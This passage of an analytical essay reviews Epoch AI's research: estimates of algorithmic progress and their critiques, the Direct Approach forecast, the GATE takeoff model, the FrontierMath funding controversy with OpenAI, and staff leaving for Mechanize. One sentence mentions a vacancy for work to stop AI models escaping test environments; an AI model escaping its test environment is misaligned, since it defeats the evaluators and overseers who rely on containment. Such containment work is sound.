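The formula for effective data has the same form. If newer models do better than older ones with the same compute, the fitted value of b is larger, so "algorithmic progress" means whatever improves with time after allowing for compute and data. The estimates for b and c were close, at 0.159 and 0.154, which means a year of algorithmic progress improved performance about as much as multiplying compute by 2.8. For data, the yearly improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

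The next problem was how to divide the credit. Suppose an old model scores 60%. Better algorithms alone would raise it to 66%, more compute alone to 70%, and both together to 80%. If the algorithms are added first, they get 6 points of credit and compute gets 14. If compute is added first, each gets 10. A Shapley value, from game theory, is a factor's average credit over all possible orders. Here algorithms get 8 of the 20 points (40%) and compute gets 12 (60%). Including data as a third factor gives six orders to average.

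On this measure, algorithms accounted for 25% to 70% of the improvement, depending on which two models Erdil and Besiroglu compared. Their share was highest from AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the deep learning boom in image recognition, to ResNeXt-101. It was lowest from ResNeXt-101 to a later model, BiT-L, when compute mattered more.

### What "nine months" leaves out

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Epoch left the interval out of the impact report. Over three years, it makes an enormous difference:

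- Halving every 4 months means nine halvings, a saving of 512 times. A $10M training run would cost about $20,000.
- Halving every 9 months means four halvings, a saving of 16 times. The same run would cost $625,000.
- Halving every 25 months means a saving of only 2.7 times. The run would still cost about $3.7M.

The interval also includes OpenAI's earlier estimate, so the data could not rule it out. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained 15 well-known models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu thought this estimate was too slow, partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which makes algorithmic progress look smaller. But their own fit gives a halving time of nearly eight months for targets close to AlexNet's accuracy, so the choice of target cannot explain much of the gap. They also argued, perhaps rightly,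 that old models benefit from modern software when retrained, which hides some of the progress.

### The same method for language models

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It adapted the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and each token counted for more in later years. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which was close to the result for images but with a narrower range.

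From 2014 to 2023, improvements in algorithms together had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute. Compute itself grew about a millionfold, and Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to attribute 60% to 95% of the performance gains to that growth. They warned that they had not directly observed a gain of 22,000 times, or even 10,000 times, anywhere in their data. They also suspected that some innovations help large models much more than small ones, which their method did not account for.

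### Were the algorithms really improving that fast?

Whitfill (2025) objected in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the method treats every developer as having equally good algorithms in a given year. If developers with better algorithms can use less data, the models trained on the most data will tend to have worse algorithms, so the fit will undervalue data and attribute too much improvement to the passage of time.

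Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues overstated algorithmic progress. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β, the exponent on data in the scaling law, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit put it at about 0.04. They divided by this number to get the rate of progress, so Whitfill's first guess was that they had overstated it about ninefold. Applied to the whole estimate, that correction would lengthen the halving time from eight months to more than six years. Whitfill called this a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for other reasons, and the fit would understate progress if developers with the most data also had the best algorithms.

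In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter post, Anson Ho called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The post also gives a wider interval for the 2024 estimate after a data update. The estimated yearly gain is 3x, but it could be anything from 1.5x to 64x, which corresponds to a halving time of about 2 to 21 months.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from LSTMs (an older type of network) to transformers (the type nearly all language models now use), they cut it by a factor of 7.9. Even with published estimates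 for what the group could not test, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain depended on scale. Training LSTMs and transformers of different sizes showed that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 gave a 352-fold gain from switching to transformers and another 3.7-fold gain from balancing model size and data, as Chinchilla did. Together, these changes made up 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. On this account, developers found a couple of very good algorithms and got more out of them by spending more on compute, rather than finding a steady stream of better ones.

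This is a good explanation of why the estimates are so high, but the numbers are uncertain. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 result extrapolates across several orders of magnitude. An LSTM with better settings might also have scaled better. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the scaling exponents by 25% either way, the two big innovations still accounted for most of the gain.

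Better data may explain much of the rest. Beren Millidge made this case in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, and in September 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested it by training small models on different combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Overall efficiency improved by 1.57x a year, so the compute needed halved about every 18 months. Small models probably benefit more than large ones from carefully chosen data, though, and some of the new designs mattered mainly because they made larger training runs possible.

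Other estimates are much higher. In their study of benchmarks, Ho and colleagues found a gain of about 6x a year, but the estimate ranged from 1x to 50x depending on which family of Llama models they used to measure the effect of compute. They assumed that gains do not depend on scale because they had too little data to check. In the newsletter post, Anson Ho's best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, including improvements after pre-training. He finds this hard to reconcile with the models themselves. At 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not that different.

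A doubling time of nine months, or about 2.5x a year, is still a reasonable figure to quote for image recognition up to 2022, if it is quoted with its interval. Assuming that this rate will continue whatever happens to compute is riskier. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, slower growth in training compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Gains from better data are limited too, since most of the datasets in the podcast's experiment are selected from the same Common Crawl, and developers can only filter a fixed stock of text so many times.

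## What became of the plans, and how did Epoch's agenda change?

Five of Epoch's six plans for 2023 led to published work, although one took two years and produced something far more complicated than intended. The sixth, a study of scaling laws for fine-tuning, seems never to have appeared. Much of what Epoch is now known for, including its mathematics benchmark and its tracking of data centres, was not in the plans.

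### The Direct Approach

Epoch wanted a direct way to forecast when transformative AI might arrive. In the same month as the impact report, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) set out a method in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, which became known as the Direct Approach. The method starts from the Chinchilla formula, which predicts a model's loss from its size and data. Loss is hard to interpret by itself, so they needed a way to convert it into a level of ability.

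They imagined a judge who reads a text token by token and tries to work out whether a human expert or an AI model wrote it. If the judge still can't tell after a whole scientific paper, the model must be about as good as the expert at writing papers, because any regular weakness would have given it away. The calculation then goes like this:

1. Taking away E, the error that no model can remove, leaves A/N^α + B/D^β. This is the gap between the model's text and human text.
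2. The smaller the gap, the more the judge has to read. An ideal judge who starts with even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs about 1.76 / gap tokens on average.
3. Human judges need more text than an ideal judge. Epoch's staff guessed about 53 times more, with a wide range.
4. Once somebody has chosen the length of the task, these numbers give the gap the model must reach. The formula then gives the cheapest combination of N and D that reaches it, and 6 × N × D is the training compute.

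For example, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* puts a typical scientific paper at 5,600 tokens. If a human judge needs 50 times as much text as an ideal one, the ideal judge needs 112 tokens, so the gap must be 1.76 / 112, or about 0.016. With Epoch's constants, reaching that gap would take about 10^31 FLOP, around 20,000 times the compute of Grok 4.

Small changes in the assumptions change this answer greatly. Halving the gap takes about 90 times more compute. The staff's 80% range for the length of the task was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and going from one end to the other adds about 13 orders of magnitude. Lowering α and β by 0.05 each, one standard deviation in Epoch's model, raises the answer from 10^31 to about 10^37.

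At the end of 2023, Epoch AI estimated that AI able to do most economically useful tasks would need between 10^27 and 10^41 effective FLOP, meaning the compute required if algorithms stopped improving. Grok 4 probably passed the bottom of this range in July 2025. If algorithms had halved the compute needed every nine months since the start of 2024, its 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be worth about 2 × 10^27. The top of the range is 50 trillion times higher than that adjusted figure. Readers can't tell from this range whether to expect such AI in a few years or not this century, but they can see which guesses the answer depends on.

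The result is also an upper limit, because a model could be excellent at science without writing like a human scientist. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) described it as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, since it holds only if the scaling laws do. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett wrote that the approach would most likely be useless for forecasting. A commenter there pointed out that the formula ignores data quality. Developers may already have trained on nearly all the scientific papers they can get, so more web text could keep lowering the loss without making a model better at science.

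Because its method gives an upper limit on the compute required, Epoch first moved its estimates closer to 10^25 FLOP, which would turn the 10^31 above into about 10^29. It then projected spending, hardware and algorithms forward to get dates. The median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and 90% by 2084. Epoch warned readers not to treat these as its researchers' overall views. In October 2023 it also switched its spending forecast from the slow trend for the very largest training runs to the faster trend for all significant runs, a change that later cost data supported.

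### GATE

In the impact report, Epoch promised a simplified model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI automation and investment in AI reinforce each other. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy had designed a detailed model, and Epoch had written the code and run the simulations for it, as Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains. By the end of 2023, the plan had become "a sophisticated model", due in 2024. Epoch AI's *GATE* introduced it in March 2025 as the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which has more than forty parameters. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a staff member described the method for solving it as "some clunky variant of gradient descent".

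In GATE's feedback loop, investment buys chips and funds research into better chips and algorithms, which together increase effective compute. Some of this compute trains AI models, and models with more training can do more kinds of tasks. The rest runs the models as "digital workers", which produce goods and services alongside people, machines and natural resources. Part of the extra output goes back into chips and research, and the loop repeats with a larger economy.

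An imaginary planner chooses the investment levels that make a typical household as well off as possible over its lifetime. The planner foresees how valuable automation will be, so it spends heavily on AI years before the AI produces much. In Epoch's early results, investment in compute exceeded 10% of world output, about 50 times the actual level at the time. Economic growth during automation was 2 to 20 times its usual rate of about 3% a year.

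With GATE's default settings, the planner immediately puts a fifth of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Epoch called this unrealistic. The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE, were startled that the default scenario had the world economy growing 23% in 2027. Companies have since spent a great deal on AI, but far less than $20 trillion a year, so there is no reason to expect 23% growth in 2027.

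GATE assumes that enough compute can eventually automate any task, and that AI can replace people without needing robots or other equipment. Both assumptions push the results up, while leaving out progress in other technologies pushes growth down. Epoch recommended using GATE to understand how the parts interact, rather than for precise predictions. Golub, in *GATE review*, called some of the assumptions about costs "controversial" but thought that writing down equations gave people "a starting point to argue about".

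That is fair, but in its report on 2024, Epoch AI wanted GATE to do for AI what DICE, a standard model of climate economics, had done for climate policy. A year later, Epoch AI (2026) still listed fitting GATE to real-world data as future work. Until someone does this, GATE can't settle the disagreement it was built for, about how much AI will affect economic growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, with others who think world growth could exceed 30% a year.

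### The other four plans

Epoch also planned a programme on effective compute, covering both growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms. This led to the 2023 study of how energy-efficient chips can become and a long 2024 report on whether training compute could keep growing until 2030. For the 2024 report, Epoch AI examined whether growth might be limited by electricity, chip production, data or latency (delays that add up however many chips a developer uses). It concluded that growth could quite likely continue at the current rate, giving a 10,000-fold increase by 2030. Whether it does also depends on companies deciding that such large runs are worth paying for.

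The planned investigation with Open Philanthropy most likely became a 2023 review of the arguments that AI could cause explosive economic growth. According to Epoch AI, the review found that leading theories of growth allow for a tenfold rise in growth rates if AI can replace people in most tasks. The main uncertainties were regulation, physical bottlenecks, the value of superhuman abilities and the speed of automation.

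Neither Epoch's list of 19 pieces of research for 2023 nor its highlights for the next two years include a study of scaling laws for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular use, and a scaling law would have predicted how much a given amount of it helps. The closest work was a paper with Open Philanthropy and UC Berkeley on ways to improve models after their main training. Several techniques improved models as much as 10 to 100 times more training compute would have, and usually cost less than 1% to 10% of the original training. The paper compares techniques but does not give a scaling law for any of them.

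The database grew the most. The compute paper covered 123 systems. The database had over 800 by the end of 2023 and now has more than 3,200, according to Epoch AI. Estimates of training compute, which most of Epoch's trend research relies on, have grown more slowly. In 2024 Epoch added over 1,200 models but only about 170 of these estimates.

### New work and a larger staff

In 2022 Epoch mainly measured the inputs to AI, but it now also measures what AI can do. Its best-known benchmark is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch kept private so that developers could not train on them. More than 70 mathematicians helped create it, and Epoch announced it in November 2024. Experts expected that AI would be unable to solve the hardest problems for several years. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25% of the whole benchmark.

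Epoch later added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. By January 2026, AI models had collectively solved 17 of the 48 non-public problems. Epoch expected them to solve many more, so it was preparing a new benchmark of problems that no mathematician had solved but whose answers a computer could check.

In October 2025 Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines at least four benchmark scores for each model into one number. This is useful because individual tests become so easy that they no longer distinguish between the best models. In 2025 it also began developing a benchmark of long software tasks with METR, which evaluates AI models and paid for the work. The tasks require a model to build a complete piece of software, not just fix bugs.

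Epoch has also changed how it tracks computing power. The volunteers had relied on papers in which developers described their models, but companies can keep those details secret. Data centres are much harder to hide, so Epoch uses satellite images and building permits to estimate each large site's power, computing capacity and completion date. It estimates that the largest known site, which Anthropic and Amazon use in New Carlisle, has the computing capacity of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Other datasets cover chip sales, who owns and uses the chips, AI companies' revenue, and surveys of how people use AI. Epoch AI's *Join us in understanding the path of AI* recently listed a vacancy for an engineer to build cybersecurity benchmarks and stop AI models from escaping the test environment.

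Most of Epoch's output is now short. In 2025 it published 38 "data insights", each built around a single chart, and 40 newsletter issues. It published 14 longer reports and papers, 30% fewer than the year before. It also carried out 13 paid projects and consultations. Google DeepMind and xAI paid for evaluations of their models' mathematical ability, and Google DeepMind also paid for a report on AI in 2030.

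In the impact report, Epoch said that it wanted to stay small. It had the equivalent of 9 or 11 full-time staff at the time. By 2025 it had 21 full-time staff and spent $5 million. Its staff roughly doubled, which is modest growth for an organisation in a field that grew so fast. At the end of 2024, it had hoped to have 27 full-time staff a year later if it raised enough money.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

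OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the public did not know this when Epoch announced the benchmark. Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3's score, but still did not mention that OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions.

In January 2025 a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that many contributors did not know an AI company was paying for the work and would see it. Epoch had told them to protect the problems so carefully that they could not even discuss them by email. Some might have refused to help if they had known about OpenAI. Commenters added that OpenAI could benefit even without training on the problems, because it could test many small experimental models on them and keep the designs that did best, which its competitors could not do.

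Tamay Besiroglu, replying for Epoch, said that it had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder, because its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on the problems. One contributor doubted that a written promise would have been much better, since outsiders would have had no obvious way to check whether OpenAI kept it. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide the development of o3.

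The contract explains only part of the secrecy. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledged that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but had told only some of them, and not systematically. Not telling the rest was the most serious failure, because Epoch could have told them without breaking any agreement.

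O3's score also caused confusion. Besiroglu referred to a "holdout" set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, which would let Epoch check results independently. But Epoch was still preparing the set, and OpenAI was going to receive its 50 problems without the solutions. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it ran its own test. The economist Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, wrote of the "collapse" of FrontierMath. That went too far, since nobody had shown the score was false, but Epoch had given people good reason to doubt it.

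In Epoch AI's June 2025 essay on its mission, Sevilla promised to tell all future contributors who was paying, to disclose funders when releasing a benchmark, to keep ownership of new benchmarks and to give AI companies equal access. Epoch continued to work with OpenAI, which commissioned FrontierMath's Tier 4 and, in 2026, an audit of FrontierMath's data. Tier 4 holds out 20 of its 50 problems, a larger share than the original benchmark did.

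### Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu announced that he was leaving Epoch to start Mechanize with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had also worked there. Mechanize makes simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data, and its stated aim is "the full automation of the economy". Barnett and Besiroglu had developed the Direct Approach, and Erdil and Besiroglu had written the image recognition study that the nine-month figure came from. Sevilla later wrote that Besiroglu and three other employees had left for Mechanize.

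Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor to the cause of keeping the world safe from powerful AI. Another critic saw the company as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been helping to develop more capable AI. On the EA Forum, people objected that donors who worried about AI's dangers had funded Epoch, and that its staff were now using what they had learned there to speed up AI.

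Barnett replied that faster progress would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today, and that he did not expect it to cause enough long-term harm to outweigh them. Besiroglu argued that wages could rise because people would be more valuable in jobs that AI could not do. This is an odd defence given the company's goal of automating all work, but he added that people also have income from investments and government welfare.

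Sevilla answered that Epoch is not "a company incubator" and employs people with very different beliefs. Marius Hobbhahn, another co-founder, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. When Epoch AI posted Sevilla's essay on LessWrong, a reader challenged its central claim that people make better decisions when they know more about AI. The reader wrote that Epoch's staff knew more about AI than almost anyone, and three of them had just made "an incredibly bad decision".

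The objection is good, but it assumes the decision was bad. Mechanize's founders disagreed with their critics about how dangerous AI is and how much its benefits are worth, and better data on training compute would not have settled that disagreement. Epoch could avoid such departures by hiring only people who fear AI, but its forecasts would then be easier to dismiss as biased. A donor who thinks faster AI is dangerous still has to count Mechanize as a possible harm of funding Epoch.

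### Who oversees and pays for Epoch?

In early 2025 Epoch separated from Rethink Priorities and became a nonprofit with its own board. Epoch AI lists Sevilla, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Maria de la Lama as the board's four members. The board is legally responsible for Epoch but isn't very independent of it, because Sevilla runs the organisation and Davidson has advised it since its launch.

Epoch now also names donors who gave at least $70,000 and most clients who paid at least $30,000, and it discloses conflicts of interest, including its investments in AI and chip companies. Before accepting paid work that it can publish, it considers whether it will have full editorial control. It gives the size of most donations but not what OpenAI or other clients paid, so outsiders cannot tell how much it depends on the companies it evaluates.

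Epoch has depended heavily on one foundation. In 2023 it aimed to find one or two more major funders, and it has since found several smaller ones. But Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has provided about $47.8 million, roughly 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount.
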